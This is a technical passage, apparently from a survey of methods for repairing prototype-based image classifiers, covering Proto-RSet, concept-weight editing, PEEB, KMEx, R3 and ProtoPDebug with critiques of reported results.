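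The off-diagonal entries of H determine how removing one prototype changes the weights of the others. The entry for two prototypes of the same class is positive because both add to the same score, so removing one raises the other's weight. Removing a prototype lowers the weights of prototypes from different classes, since those entries are negative. In one of Donnelly and colleagues' bird models, removing a prototype of the least auklet raised the weight of another least auklet prototype from 5.0 to 9.0. It also slightly changed the weights for the parakeet auklet, the model's second choice for the image being classified.

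This redistribution can hide a fault. If a class has two prototypes of the same branch and the user removes one, the other can replace it, so the branch still affects the classification about as much as before. The user has to find and remove both prototypes.

### Memory, speed and the guarantee

The Hessian has one row and one column for every weight in the layer. A standard ProtoPNet for birds has 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes, which makes 400,000 weights and a Hessian with 160 billion entries. Donnelly and colleagues put its size at 5.12 terabytes, but they appear to have counted bits instead of bytes. At four bytes per entry, it takes 640 gigabytes, far too much for an ordinary graphics card.

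They avoid the problem by letting each prototype count only towards its own class. This leaves 2,000 weights and a Hessian with 4 million entries. The paper gives the Hessian's size as 128 megabytes, but that figure is again in megabits, and the correct size is 16 megabytes. The restriction also removes the negative weights to other classes that Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Donnelly and colleagues tested Proto-RSet on photographs of birds, cars and dogs, using six feature extractors for each of the three subjects. They removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes, one after another. Setting up Proto-RSet for a trained network took less than 20 minutes in all 18 cases, and each removal took a few seconds at most. Test accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

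The paper is inconsistent about which other method kept its accuracy. It was only strict removal with a refit according to the text, but only the penalised refit according to the caption of the results graph. Either way, a simple refit of the last layer preserved accuracy about as well as Proto-RSet did. The mathematics would suggest this, since the centre of the ellipsoid after a cut is an estimate of the weights that a strict refit would find. The owner could also compare the loss after a strict refit with θ and get the same kind of warning, only more slowly.

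Proto-RSet's guarantee that performance is preserved covers only the loss on the training images, so performance on new images may still drop. The guarantee also relies on the second-order approximation, which becomes less accurate as the weights move away from w*, for example after many removals. The owner can check whether the approximation still holds, with little computation, by calculating the new layer's true loss from the stored similarities.

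A user can also require a prototype to have at least a certain weight, for example because it shows an important body part. The layers that meet this requirement fill only part of the ellipsoid, and that part is not an ellipsoid, so the software handles such requirements after all removals by searching for the lowest-loss weights that meet them. When Donnelly and colleagues required up to 100 random prototypes in this way, test accuracy stayed steady. Raising the weights by hand greatly reduced accuracy, even when they refitted the layer afterwards.

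### The user study

To test whether lay people can repair a network with Proto-RSet, Donnelly and colleagues trained one with known faults. They added a coloured square to every training photograph of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species, and left photographs of the other 100 species unchanged. The validation and test photographs had no squares. From many trained networks, they picked the one with the largest gap between training and validation accuracy, which suggested that it relied heavily on the squares.

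Participants from Prolific then looked through the prototypes and removed those that focused on a square. Of the 51 who finished, the researchers excluded 20 who had found almost none of the clearest cases or had removed more than two prototypes from photographs without squares. The results therefore describe the 31 who did the task reasonably well.

These users removed 80.8 prototypes each on average and took 33.6 minutes in all. The researchers then applied the other methods to the same lists of rejected prototypes. One of these methods, Bontempelli and colleagues' ProtoPDebug, trains the whole network further with a penalty on rejected prototypes.

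| Method | Computation (minutes) | Change in validation accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0.0 | −6.4 (standard deviation 2.9) |
| Refit with L1 penalty | 8.4 | −0.6 (0.6) |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 (10.4) |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 (0.7) |

Proto-RSet needed about one forty-fifth of ProtoPDebug's computing time. The comparison favours the other methods, because their times cover a single update with the full list, while Proto-RSet updated the model repeatedly as the user worked. For a single round of corrections, though, Proto-RSet saves little time over a penalised refit. Users spent about half an hour looking at prototypes, so the refit would have extended the job from 34 minutes to about 40. The speed matters more when a user wants to see the effect of each removal before deciding on the next.

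ProtoPDebug had the best average accuracy, but its standard deviation was 10.4 points, and some of its models were much worse than the original. The penalised refit came within 0.1 points of Proto-RSet, so accuracy is no reason to prefer Proto-RSet. Its clearer advantage is the guarantee that a rejected prototype stays out of the model. Strict removal would give the same guarantee, but the study did not include it.

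To measure how many confounds remained, Donnelly and colleagues took the choices of one user who had found all the clearest cases and counted the prototypes with more than half of their box on a square. These made up 0.5% of the prototypes after Proto-RSet and 6.3% after ProtoPDebug. The counts, 7 and 21, differ less than the percentages because the Proto-RSet model had more prototypes (the figures imply about 1,400, compared with about 330). The user had not rejected any of the 7, so Proto-RSet had carried out every request.

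The users may have removed too many prototypes. The researchers had identified only 27 as clearly confounded, a third of the number users removed on average. Most of the other removed prototypes came from photographs with squares, but some probably matched the bird. This may partly explain why zeroing reduced accuracy so much on photographs without squares.

### When the software refuses a removal

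Donnelly and colleagues also repaired a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven categories. The researchers, who were not skin specialists, rejected 10 of its 21 prototypes for missing the lesion or duplicating another prototype. Proto-RSet removed nine of the 10. The simpler model's test accuracy was 71.0%, up from 70.4%.

It blocked the removal of the tenth, which appeared to be a confound. When the researchers overrode the block and removed all ten, accuracy fell to 57.9%. Such a warning is especially useful in a small model, because with an average of three prototypes per category, there may be nothing left to replace the one the user rejects.

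A refusal shows only that the model needs the prototype to fit the training data, not that the prototype is valid. If a confound appears in most training images of a class, a prototype that matches it reduces the training loss, so it is hard to remove. Donnelly and colleagues allowed for this in the bird study by raising θ from 1.1 to 1.2 times the lowest loss, because the training photographs contained the squares. For the skin lesions, the drop in test accuracy can't show whether the prototypes were valid either. If the test images have the same confound as the training images, removing a prototype that matches it will reduce accuracy on both.

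The owner can add prototypes and try again instead of overriding a refusal. The software picks a random training image, takes one patch vector from its grid, and stores it as a new prototype. It repeats this as often as the owner wants, then recalculates the ellipsoid and reapplies all earlier removals. The new prototypes are already real patches, so they need no projection.

For the skin lesions, Donnelly and colleagues added 25 prototypes, 9 of which showed mostly background. They could then remove these 9 along with all 10 they had originally targeted. The final model had the same accuracy as the original, 70.4%, but it had more prototypes (27), and the user had to inspect the 25 new ones.

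### Removing a concept from every prediction for a class

The same kind of edit works for concepts. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) tested it in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* on models they built from ordinary pretrained networks. To add a concept such as "stripes", they collected 50 images with stripes and 50 without, and found the direction in feature space that best separated the two groups. The concept's value for a new image is the position of the image's features along that direction. A linear classifier layer then predicts the class from the concept values.

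If a concept has no example images, its direction can come from text. CLIP is a network that places images and text in the same feature space, so the text "stripes" can provide the direction for that concept. Whether the direction comes from example images or text, the feature extractor stays frozen and the training images need no concept labels.

A user can edit such a model by setting a concept's weight to zero for one class. For example, if every table in the training images has a dog next to it, the model may treat "dog" as evidence for a table. Removing that weight applies to every image, whereas a test-time intervention applies to only one. The concept remains in the model and can still count towards other classes. Deleting it from the concept predictor as well is a larger update, for which Lin and colleagues use influence functions.

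Zeroing a concept, like zeroing a prototype, makes the class lose part of its score. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compensate by scaling up the remaining positive weights until they add up to the original total. Suppose the class "table" has weights of 2 for "dog", 1.5 for "legs" and 0.5 for "wood". Removing "dog" reduces the total from 4 to 2, so the other two weights double, to 3 and 1. Proto-RSet calculates from the training data which weights should rise, whereas this rule raises them all in proportion and needs no data.

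The edits were tested in ten situations where a class appeared with one kind of object in training and another in testing, such as tables pictured with dogs in training and with cats in testing. The results table shows the average accuracy on the affected class. Some models had a residual part, a second linear layer that predicts the class directly from the features to make up for missing concepts.

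| Model | Unedited (%) | Concept removed (%) | Removed and rescaled (%) | Fine-tuned on test-like images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 65.6 | 68.6 | 75.0 | 85.9 |
| Concepts and residual part | 65.7 | 67.2 | 71.3 | 86.1 |

In the models without a residual part, removing the concept alone raised accuracy in five of the ten situations and lowered it in three. When the remaining weights were also rescaled to restore the class's total weight, accuracy rose in eight situations and never fell. Most of the average gain therefore came from the rescaling. The gain was smaller in models with a residual part, probably because that part can still use information about the dog after the concept is removed.

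In these tests, the researchers knew which concept was at fault. In another study, they asked 30 machine learning practitioners to find the faults themselves. For each of nine models, participants saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for one class and chose which to remove. They did not know what was wrong with the training images and saw no accuracy figures until the end.

Participants removed an average of 3.65 concepts per model in 34.3 seconds. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. Removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%, so the gain came from the participants' choices. A search that used test images to pick the best concepts did only slightly better, at 74.0%. Fine-tuning on images like those in the test reached 82.4%. A user can therefore get about half the benefit of fine-tuning on new images in about half a minute, without any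 data.

Each of the 30 participants raised the nine models' average accuracy, but only 8 improved every model. This time, models with a residual part gained almost as much as those without one (9.4 points compared with 9.9), so a residual part does not always weaken an edit.

The figures describe only the class the participants edited, and the effect on the whole model is much smaller. In one model with a residual part, every keyboard in the training data appeared with a cat. The participants' edits raised accuracy on keyboards from 52.0% to 78.8%, but accuracy over all five classes rose only from 76.4% to 81.1%. The improvement on keyboards alone would have raised overall accuracy by about 5.4 points, but it rose by 4.7, so accuracy on the other four classes fell slightly. An owner should therefore check the other classes after every edit.

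### Editing the text that defines a class

Users of PEEB, a bird classifier by Pham, Chen and colleagues (2024), edit words instead of weights. Each species has a short description for each of 12 body parts, such as "stout, conical, and orange" for a cardinal's beak. A text encoder turns each description into a vector. The image side of the model finds the same 12 parts in a photograph and produces a vector for each. A species' score is the sum of 12 dot products, each between a part's image vector and the vector of its description.

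The text vectors act like the weights of a classifier layer, since they determine how the image features add up to a class score. Changing a description changes those weights for one species without training. The user can also add a species by writing 12 new descriptions.

Pham and colleagues demonstrate this with a photograph of an eastern bluebird, which was not among the model's 200 species. The model classified it as an indigo bunting, which is also blue. The researchers copied the bunting's descriptions, changed those of the throat and wings to fit the bluebird, and added the result as species 201. The match score between the wings and their description rose from 0.57 to 0.74, and the model now classified the photograph correctly. The bluebird's probability was only 4.5%, although an even spread over 201 species would give each 0.5%.

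PEEB's descriptions determine its predictions. Without training on the bird dataset's own species labels, PEEB classified 64.33% of the test photographs correctly. When Pham and colleagues randomly swapped descriptions between species, accuracy fell to 0.88%, close to chance. In the same test, the accuracy of a CLIP-based classifier that receives each species' name along with a description fell only from 53.78% to 52.88%, so it was relying on the names. Editing that classifier's descriptions would have changed the explanation but hardly affected the predictions.

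Correcting the descriptions was harder than writing new ones. The language model GPT-4 had written the original descriptions, and the researchers checked those for 20 species by hand and found errors in 45% of them. They had GPT-4 revise the text using a bird guide, but substituting the revised descriptions did not by itself improve accuracy.

The reason is that PEEB was trained on the faulty text. GPT-4 described the belly of the blue bunting as "soft, creamy white" although it is blue, and used the same words for other species whose bellies are cinnamon or yellow. PEEB therefore learned to connect "creamy white" with several wrong colours. A correct description does not match what the image side has learned, just as a corrected concept predictor may no longer suit a label predictor that adapted to its mistakes.

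Pham and colleagues then looked for descriptions that the model interpreted correctly and revised the descriptions of only 17 species. Accuracy on those species rose by 10.8 points on average, and overall accuracy rose from 64.33% to 65.14%. They chose species where the edit was likely to work, so the 10.8-point gain is not a valid estimate for the other 183. A user should test a new description on a few photographs before relying on it.

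### Replacing the layer with a k-means classifier

When the explanations from the whole layer are poor, the owner can replace it. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called KMEx. It passes all training images through the frozen feature extractor and clusters the resulting vectors of each class with k-means. The centre of each cluster becomes a prototype, and users see the training image closest to it. A new image receives the class of the nearest prototype.

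The method was meant for ordinary classifiers, but it needs only a feature extractor and labelled images. Gautam and colleagues also apply it to the features of existing prototype networks, where it can place prototypes to better cover the variety within a class. They emphasise that the result is a new model, not an explanation of the old one, because it computes its predictions differently. The owner must therefore test its accuracy again.

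In *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) examine the benefits of such a replacement. They show that an ordinary linear layer can be seen as a set of prototypes, since each class has one weight vector and the score measures how well the image matches it. But these vectors are poor examples of their classes. On the bird data, the average cosine similarity between a class's weight vector and the features of its own images was 0.51, where 1 means the same direction. With five k-means prototypes per class, it was 0.87. A linear layer is trained only to separate the classes, so nothing keeps its weight vectors close to the data.

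The better prototypes reduced accuracy only slightly. With a ResNet-34 feature extractor, the linear layer classified 79.1% of the bird test images correctly and the k-means layer 78.6%. A ProtoPNet that the researchers trained for comparison reached 66.4%, but it is a weak baseline because it scored well below the results Chen and colleagues report for their own ProtoPNet.

However, each k-means prototype represents a whole image, because the network averages the features of all patches before the last layer. A user can see that a photograph resembles another photograph of a woodpecker but not whether the match depends on the head or the tree trunk. Boubekki and Clemmensen also tried clustering individual patches and choosing the class whose prototypes matched the most patches. Explaining predictions by image parts in this way reduced accuracy to 75.2%, even though the feature extractor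 stayed the same. Including features from earlier layers, which give finer explanation maps, reduced it to 52.8%.

K-means groups the features that the extractor provides, but neither it nor any other edit of the classifier layer can repair them. If the extractor produces nearly the same vector for a barred wing and a patch of striped bark, any prototype that matches one will also match the other. Raising that prototype's weight increases the influence of both matches, and setting the weight to zero removes both the bark and the wing from the explanation.

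## Replacing poor prototypes and realigning the network

Refitting the classifier layer improves only how the network uses its existing prototypes. If none of them shows the feature that identifies a species, the owner has to supply a new prototype, and the rest of the network has to adapt to it. Proto-RSet can add random patches as prototypes, but it does not check their quality or change the feature extractor. R3 (reward reweighing, reselection and retraining) filters new prototypes by quality and then trains the network to use them. *Improving Prototypical Part Networks with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (Netzorg, Li and Yu, 2023) described the first version, and Li and colleagues presented a revised version at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024.

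Reweighing and reselection change only the prototypes, using a reward model trained on people's ratings. Retraining then adjusts the feature extractor and the classifier layer. The effects are clearest in a ProtoPNet with a VGG-19 feature extractor and ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species, because its accuracy fell furthest and recovered most.

### Moving a prototype towards better patches

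Reweighing is meant for mediocre prototypes. R3 averages each prototype's reward over the training photographs of its class, about 30 of them, and updates the prototype if the average is below a threshold. For the VGG-19 network, this threshold was 0.40. The update finds the patch in each photograph that lies closest to the prototype, then moves the prototype to maximise

sum over the photographs of r / (λd² + 1)

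Here r is the reward for the prototype's heat map on one photograph, d² is the squared distance from the prototype to the closest patch, and λ is a constant set to 100 in these experiments. Only the prototype moves, so the sum grows when the prototype gets closer to patches with high rewards.

Suppose a class has two training photographs, A and B. The closest patch in each is at a squared distance of 0.01 from the prototype, and the directions from the prototype to the two patches are at right angles. The reward is 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B, so the sum starts at 0.8/2 + 0.2/2 = 0.5. Moving the prototype onto A's patch puts it at a squared distance of 0.02 from B's patch and raises the sum to 0.8 + 0.2/3 = 0.87. Moving it onto B's patch instead lowers the sum to 0.8/3 + 0.2 = 0.47, so the prototype moves towards A.

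This step can't fix a prototype that matches foliage, because the closest patch in every photograph is also foliage and has a low reward. Netzorg and colleagues found that prototypes with a quality rating of 1 did not change, while those rated 2 or higher were more likely to improve.

The formula also makes short moves more likely than long ones. By its derivative, each photograph pulls on the prototype with a strength proportional to r · d / (λd² + 1)². With λ = 100 and equal rewards, the pull is strongest at a squared distance of about 0.003. It falls to a twelfth of that strength at a squared distance of 0.1 and to about one three-hundredth at 1, so a good patch in a distant part of the feature space has almost no influence.

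### Replacing a prototype outright

Reselection deals with the worst prototypes by discarding them. In the VGG-19 network, a prototype qualified if its average reward was below 0.25. The software then searches for a substitute:

1. It picks a random training photograph of the same class and a random patch from it.
2. It puts the patch in the prototype's place and averages the reward over all training photographs of the class.
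3. It keeps the patch if the average is above an acceptance threshold, here 0.43, and if no other prototype is the same patch. Otherwise it tries another patch.

The thresholds need tuning for each network. Across the six bird networks, the rejection threshold ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 and the acceptance threshold from 0.40 to 0.50. Netzorg and colleagues chose them by looking for clusters of low rewards among each network's prototypes.

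Netzorg and colleagues found that picking patches at random and accepting the first adequate one took less computation than searching for the patch with the highest reward, and gave more varied prototypes. Such a search would tend to return the same conspicuous body part repeatedly.

Some duplicates still remain because the check in the third step excludes only identical patches, so two photographs of the same species can each supply a head prototype. Reweighing can worsen this by pulling several prototypes towards the same high-reward patches. Li and colleagues suggest collecting ratings for several prototypes at once, so that a reward model could account for variety.

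R3 changes a large part of the explanation component. In the VGG-19 network, reselection replaced 384 of the 2,000 prototypes and reweighing moved 644. Across all six networks, reselection replaced 11–19% of the prototypes and reweighing moved 30–43%.

The paper is inconsistent about whether reweighing or reselection comes first. The algorithm starts with reweighing, while the results tables list reselection first. If reselection comes first, its substitutes already score too high for reweighing, so no prototype is counted in both steps and R3 changed 51% of the VGG-19 network's prototypes. If reweighing comes first, R3 may move some prototypes and then discard them, so the share of prototypes changed could be as low as 32%.

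### Why accuracy collapses before retraining

After both steps, the VGG-19 network's explanations were much better by the available measures. Its average reward rose from 0.46 to 0.64, and its activation precision rose from 63.12% to 82.72%. But its accuracy dropped from 77.58% to 50.41%.

The rest of the network still fitted the old prototypes. Training had gathered each species' patches around them, but a randomly chosen patch has no such cluster. In ProtoPNet's similarity formula, squared distances of 0.0014 and 0.1 give similarities of about 6.5 and 2.4. If a bird was at the first distance from the old prototype and is at the second from the new one, its class score falls by about 4 if the prototype's weight is 1.

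Birds of other species may also match the new prototype well. The reward model scores a heat map on whether it covers an informative part of a bird, not on whether that part distinguishes one species from another. The head of one sparrow species can receive a high reward and still resemble the heads of five others. The classifier weights also still reflect how useful the old prototypes were.

Reselection seems to cause most of the loss in accuracy. Li and colleagues report accuracy after each step for two other prototype networks, ProtoPFormer and Huang and colleagues' improved ProtoPNet. ProtoPFormer extracts features with a vision transformer, a network that relates all patches of an image to one another. Reselection lowered accuracy by 10.9 percentage points for ProtoPFormer and 9.7 for the improved ProtoPNet, while reweighing lowered it by only another 1.6 and 2.4 points, respectively.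 This fits how the steps differ, since reselection can move a prototype to a quite different part of the feature space.

### Retraining the rest of the network

Retraining continues from the current weights with ProtoPNet's original training loss. The clustering and separation losses now arrange the patches around the new prototypes, and the classifier weights adapt to the new similarities. This realignment raised the VGG-19 network's accuracy to 79.60%, two points above the original.

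The table shows the results for all six networks. Accuracies are averages over five runs, and the last two columns compare the retrained network with the original.

| Feature extractor (prototypes per class) | Original accuracy (%) | After changing prototypes (%) | After retraining (%) | Net change (points) | Change in reward | Change in activation precision (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
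| VGG-19 (5) | 76.33 | 62.76 | 77.80 | +1.47 | +0.10 | +16.30 |
| VGG-19 (10) | 77.58 | 50.41 | 79.60 | +2.02 | +0.21 | +18.50 |
| ResNet-34 (10) | 78.73 | 58.11 | 80.21 | +1.48 | +0.14 | +6.60 |
| ResNet-50 (10) | 78.52 | 56.36 | 80.25 | +1.73 | +0.18 | +12.07 |
| DenseNet-121 (10) | 79.64 | 54.67 | 80.42 | +0.78 | +0.10 | +23.16 |
| DenseNet-161 (10) | 79.75 | 62.75 | 79.48 | −0.27 | +0.08 | +5.04 |

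Accuracy fell by 13.6 to 27.2 points before retraining. After retraining, the net change was between −0.27 and +2.02 points, which is small enough for sampling error to matter. Because of the initial drop, an owner should not use the network between the second and third steps, even if its prototypes look good.

The retraining loss contains no reward, so it does not directly keep the prototypes on parts that people approve of, but they mostly stayed there. This is probably because a prototype that starts on a bird's head has other heads as its nearest patches, and the clustering loss only draws the prototype and those patches closer together. On average, retraining raised the reward from 0.58 to 0.60 and activation precision from 86.11% to 86.83%.

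Li and colleagues' claim that retraining does not hurt either measure is true only of the averages. Activation precision fell in two of the six networks, from 82.72% to 81.62% for VGG-19 with ten prototypes and from 83.69% to 83.52% for ResNet-50. The reward of DenseNet-161 fell from 0.57 to 0.56. These losses are small compared with the gains from the first two steps.

Retraining also makes R3 much slower than refitting the classifier layer. Netzorg and colleagues report that it takes 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and roughly three hours. The 2024 version gives no computing time. For comparison, the initial training took at most 50 epochs. Searching for new patches also takes computation, because scoring one candidate requires running the reward model on all of the class's training photographs.

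### Whether better explanations improve accuracy

Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy and interpretability do not conflict in the long run. In their view, the old background prototypes were shortcuts with limited predictive power. Removing them lowers accuracy temporarily, but the network then learns from better evidence, and both accuracy and interpretability improve. They illustrate this with a qualitative curve that is not based on measurements.

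The results support part of the claim. In five of the six networks, the final model had better accuracy, reward and activation precision than the original. Ranking the networks by their gain in reward or by their gain in accuracy gives the same order, apart from one tie in reward.

Activation precision, which did not guide the update, fits the claim less well. DenseNet-121 had the largest gain in activation precision but the second-smallest gain in accuracy. The two DenseNets gained the least accuracy, but they also started with the highest accuracy, so another possible explanation for the pattern is that they may have had less to gain from further training.

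Separating these explanations would require a control in which the original ProtoPNet, with its prototypes unchanged, was trained for the same number of extra epochs. The researchers report no such control. If it also gained one or two points, better prototypes would explain little of the improvement. The researchers also report no model in which only the classifier layer was refitted after the prototypes changed, so the results don't show how much of the recovery depended on retraining the feature extractor.

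The test with fewer ratings is the closest thing to a control. When the reward model had learned from only 100 or 200 ratings, the ensemble went through the same steps but ended below its original accuracy. Extra training therefore does not guarantee a gain, and the choice of new prototypes affects the final accuracy. But we can't tell from this comparison how much the original networks would have improved from longer training alone.

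Netzorg and colleagues found that the first version of R3 lowered the accuracy of individual networks and improved accuracy only when several were combined in an ensemble. They used roughly 300 ratings and changed at most 28% of each network's prototypes, while the later version used 500 ratings and changed more prototypes. Neither version tests which of these differences explains why individual networks lost accuracy in the first version but gained it in the later one.

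A lasting conflict could also arise when useful features, such as texture or contrast, look odd to raters. R3 will then move or replace the prototypes that show these features, and retraining may not find equally useful substitutes. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest studying how a model might challenge the human ratings.

The evidence is fairly good that R3 can improve prototypes without a lasting loss of accuracy. The claim that better prototypes cause higher accuracy remains unproven.

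### Cars and other prototype networks

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on Stanford Cars, a set of 16,185 photographs of 196 car models. Accuracy followed the same pattern, falling by 15.5 to 27.4 points before retraining and ending 0.56 to 1.98 points above its original value. All six networks improved, including DenseNet-161, which had lost accuracy on birds. The average reward rose from 0.72 to 0.86. As in the bird experiment, there was no control with equal training, which weakens these results.

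R3 brought smaller gains to the two more advanced bird networks. The first, ProtoPFormer, has global prototypes for the whole bird and local ones for details, and R3 updated both. The second, by Huang and colleagues, combines features from early and late layers to keep track of where each feature lies in the image, and each of its prototypes counts only towards its own class.

| Network | Measure | Original | After reselection | After reweighing | After retraining |
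|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPFormer | Accuracy (%) | 84.27 | 73.35 | 71.79 | 85.31 |
| ProtoPFormer | Reward, global prototypes | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| ProtoPFormer | Reward, local prototypes | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Improved ProtoPNet | Accuracy (%) | 85.03 | 75.30 | 72.89 | 85.82 |
| Improved ProtoPNet | Reward | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

In the improved ProtoPNet, reselection lowered accuracy by 9.7 points and raised reward by 0.02, while reweighing lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and raised reward by 0.04. Reweighing may therefore be the better first step if a network's prototypes are already good. Huang and colleagues designed this network to make prototypes more consistent and stable, but Li and colleagues don't report its consistency or stability scores after R3, so it is unclear whether the update preserved those qualities.

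### Retraining on data that still contain the confound

R3 retrains the network on the same photographs that produced its faults, so a confound could return. This would show up in activation precision but not in accuracy on the ordinary bird data, where the test photographs show the same habitats as the training photographs. Activation precision changed little during retraining, which suggests that few prototypes went back to activating on the background.

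*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) reports a harder test on two datasets with known confounds, Waterbirds and MetaShift. In Waterbirds, water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. The main measure was worst-group accuracy, which on Waterbirds is the accuracy for the combination of bird and background that the model classifies worst.

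Six people removed prototypes or concepts that they considered spurious. The researchers then trained each edited model further in the ordinary way. They retrained all of PIP-Net, a prototype network in which classes can share prototypes, for half the original number of epochs. For the post-hoc concept bottleneck model, they retrained only the classifier layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column shows the researchers' own method, CBDebug.

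| Model and dataset | Original | Removal only | Removal and ordinary retraining | Removal and CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9 (2.7) | 74.4 (2.2) | 72.5 (1.0) | 79.4 (4.3) |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4 (2.0) | 55.0 (2.6) | 53.3 (2.1) | 57.3 (3.1) |
| Concept model, Waterbirds | 25.8 (3.0) | 13.9 (15.8) | 33.2 (6.4) | 51.9 (16.2) |
| Concept model, MetaShift | 84.5 (2.2) | 73.9 (15.0) | 84.4 (2.7) | 89.3 (1.3) |

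For PIP-Net, ordinary retraining undid most of the benefit of removal. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the removed correlations returned to the model. The differences of 1.9 and 1.7 points are no larger than the spread between sessions, so this is only weak evidence of relapse.

In the concept model, for example, "forest" and "tree" were among the five main concepts for land birds before the update. After users removed background concepts and the researchers retrained the layer, "bamboo", another background concept, entered the top five, so the model still used the background to identify land birds.

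In other respects, the concept model behaved like the networks in R3, in that removal alone did a lot of harm and retraining repaired it. Enouen and Galhotra think the number of concepts explains the difference from PIP-Net. The concept model had only 10 to 30, which left few to replace the ones users removed, while PIP-Net had 100 to 200.

CBDebug tries to prevent relapse by changing how much each training photograph counts. It records how strongly each photograph activates the removed concepts and pairs these values with the photograph's class. It then makes a second set of records with the class labels shuffled, which breaks any link between concept and class. A small classifier estimates the probability η that a record comes from the shuffled set, and the photograph receives the weight

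u = η / (1 − η)

Suppose half the photographs show water birds, 90% of the water birds appear against water, and 90% of the land birds appear against land. Water birds on water make up 45% of the real records but 25% of the shuffled ones, so their ideal weight is 25/45, about 0.56. Water birds on land make up 5% of the real records and 25% of the shuffled ones, so their weight is 5. With these weights, the background no longer helps the model predict the class.

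Very large weights can make training unstable because a few photographs dominate it. CBDebug therefore also alters photographs with low weights, mostly those that fit the confound. For PIP-Net, it pastes in patches from removed prototypes and keeps the class label, so a photograph of a water bird may now include a piece of bamboo. On Waterbirds, PIP-Net needed both measures. Worst-group accuracy was 74.2% with weights alone and 75.5% with altered photographs alone, close to the 74.4% from removing prototypes without retraining.

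The weights could in principle be used in R3's retraining step, which also minimises a loss over training photographs. But CBDebug assumes that a rejected concept is irrelevant to every class, so it would not suit a confound such as snow, which is valid evidence for some classes.

### Splitting a prototype that mixes two parts

Replacing a prototype that matches heads in some photographs and wings in others is wasteful, since both parts may be useful. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) presents YoursProtoP, a method developed for PIP-Net that splits such a prototype in two. The method keeps almost all of the network frozen, so it doesn't need a general realignment.

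In PIP-Net, each prototype is an output channel of the network rather than a separately stored vector. A softmax makes the activations of all channels add up to 1 at every patch, so when one channel's activation rises, the total of the others falls. The classifier layer receives each channel's highest activation and can give it only a non-negative weight.

YoursProtoP begins by copying the mixed channel and its classifier weights. The two copies then share the activation, so a patch that activated the original channel at 0.98 activates each copy at 0.98/1.98, about 0.495. Since both copies have the original weights, together they add almost the same amount to each class score as the original channel did.

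Next, a user looks at the patches that activate the prototype most and labels each one as concept A, concept B or something else. The software adds reference patches that strongly activate other prototypes. Training then changes only the two copies, with a different loss for each group of patches:

- For concept A, the loss is −log(p), where p is the first copy's activation.
- For concept B, it is −log(p) for the second copy's activation.
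- For reference patches, it is 2 · max(0, −log(1 − p) − 0.1), added up over both copies. This is zero until an activation exceeds about 0.095.

The softmax tends to lower one copy's activation when the other's rises, so each copy learns to respond to its own concept. Finally, the method gives the two channels new classifier weights and trains only those weights for one epoch.

The software can suggest which prototypes to split, so users don't have to inspect hundreds of them. For each prototype, it links patches with similar features and finds groups in which every patch is linked to every other. A prototype is a candidate for splitting if it has at least two of these groups, each with two or more patches. The software ranks candidates by how much their groups differ. It can also use the groups as labels and split the prototype without user input.

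Michalski and colleagues automatically split ten prototypes on the bird data. Accuracy stayed at 84.3%, and purity, the share of a prototype's top patches that show its most frequent body part, rose from 0.84 to 0.90. According to the text, this rise refers to the split prototypes, but in the results table they compare it with the averages of whole networks. The comparison is misleading because splitting ten prototypes could hardly raise the average of hundreds by that much.

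Ten splits are also too few to show that splitting preserves accuracy. On FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds whose parts are known exactly, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew. Purity improved most during the first splits, so splitting only the worst prototypes may work best.

Participants generally agreed with the software's choices. In a study with 18 participants for each of three datasets, people judged 91.7% of the suggested bird prototypes to be inconsistent and rated 88.3% of the split ones as more consistent than before. For cars, the figures were 86.1% and 84.2%. For cats and dogs, they were 70.6% and 80.4%, and participants often disagreed about which patches belonged together, perhaps because some prototypes mixed more than two concepts. Participants knew they were judging the result of their own corrections, which may have made their ratings more favourable.

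The bird task took participants about six minutes. Selecting and splitting ten prototypes took less than an hour on a consumer graphics card, while training the original network took about five hours on a much more powerful one. Showing users the result during the session required eight graphics cards for at most two users at a time.

Each split produces only two prototypes, so a prototype that mixes the head, wing and belly must be split more than once. Michalski and colleagues suggest this approach but did not test it.

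## Fine-tuning with penalties on rejected prototypes

R3's retraining step does not penalize a prototype for returning to a background patch. ProtoPDebug, which Bontempelli and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023, adds the user's verdicts to the loss, so every training step penalizes matches to rejected patches.

Bontempelli and colleagues considered two simpler repairs and found that both can fail. If the owner deletes a bad prototype and trains the others further, one of them can learn the same confound. Deleting it and refitting only the classifier layer works only if the class still has at least one good prototype, and a strong confound can prevent the network from learning any. In a test with coloured squares on the training photographs, both prototypes of one species matched the square. After the researchers added a loss term that pushes prototypes of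 the same class apart, one prototype still matched the square and the other matched nothing useful.

### The loop and its two losses

ProtoPDebug works in rounds. Each cut-out the user rejects goes into a set of forbidden patches, and each one the user wants to keep goes into a set of valid patches. The software then trains the network further from its current weights. Both sets carry over to the next round, and the process ends when the user finds no more confounds.

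Training minimises ProtoPNet's original loss plus two new terms:

cross-entropy + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep + λf · For + λr · Rem

The forgetting loss, For, takes the highest similarity between any prototype of a class and any patch forbidden for that class, then averages this over the v classes:

For = (1/v) · Σ over classes of max similarity(prototype, forbidden patch)

Suppose there are two classes and one patch that the user has forbidden for both. The strongest similarity to that patch is 2.4 in one class and 0.7 in the other, so

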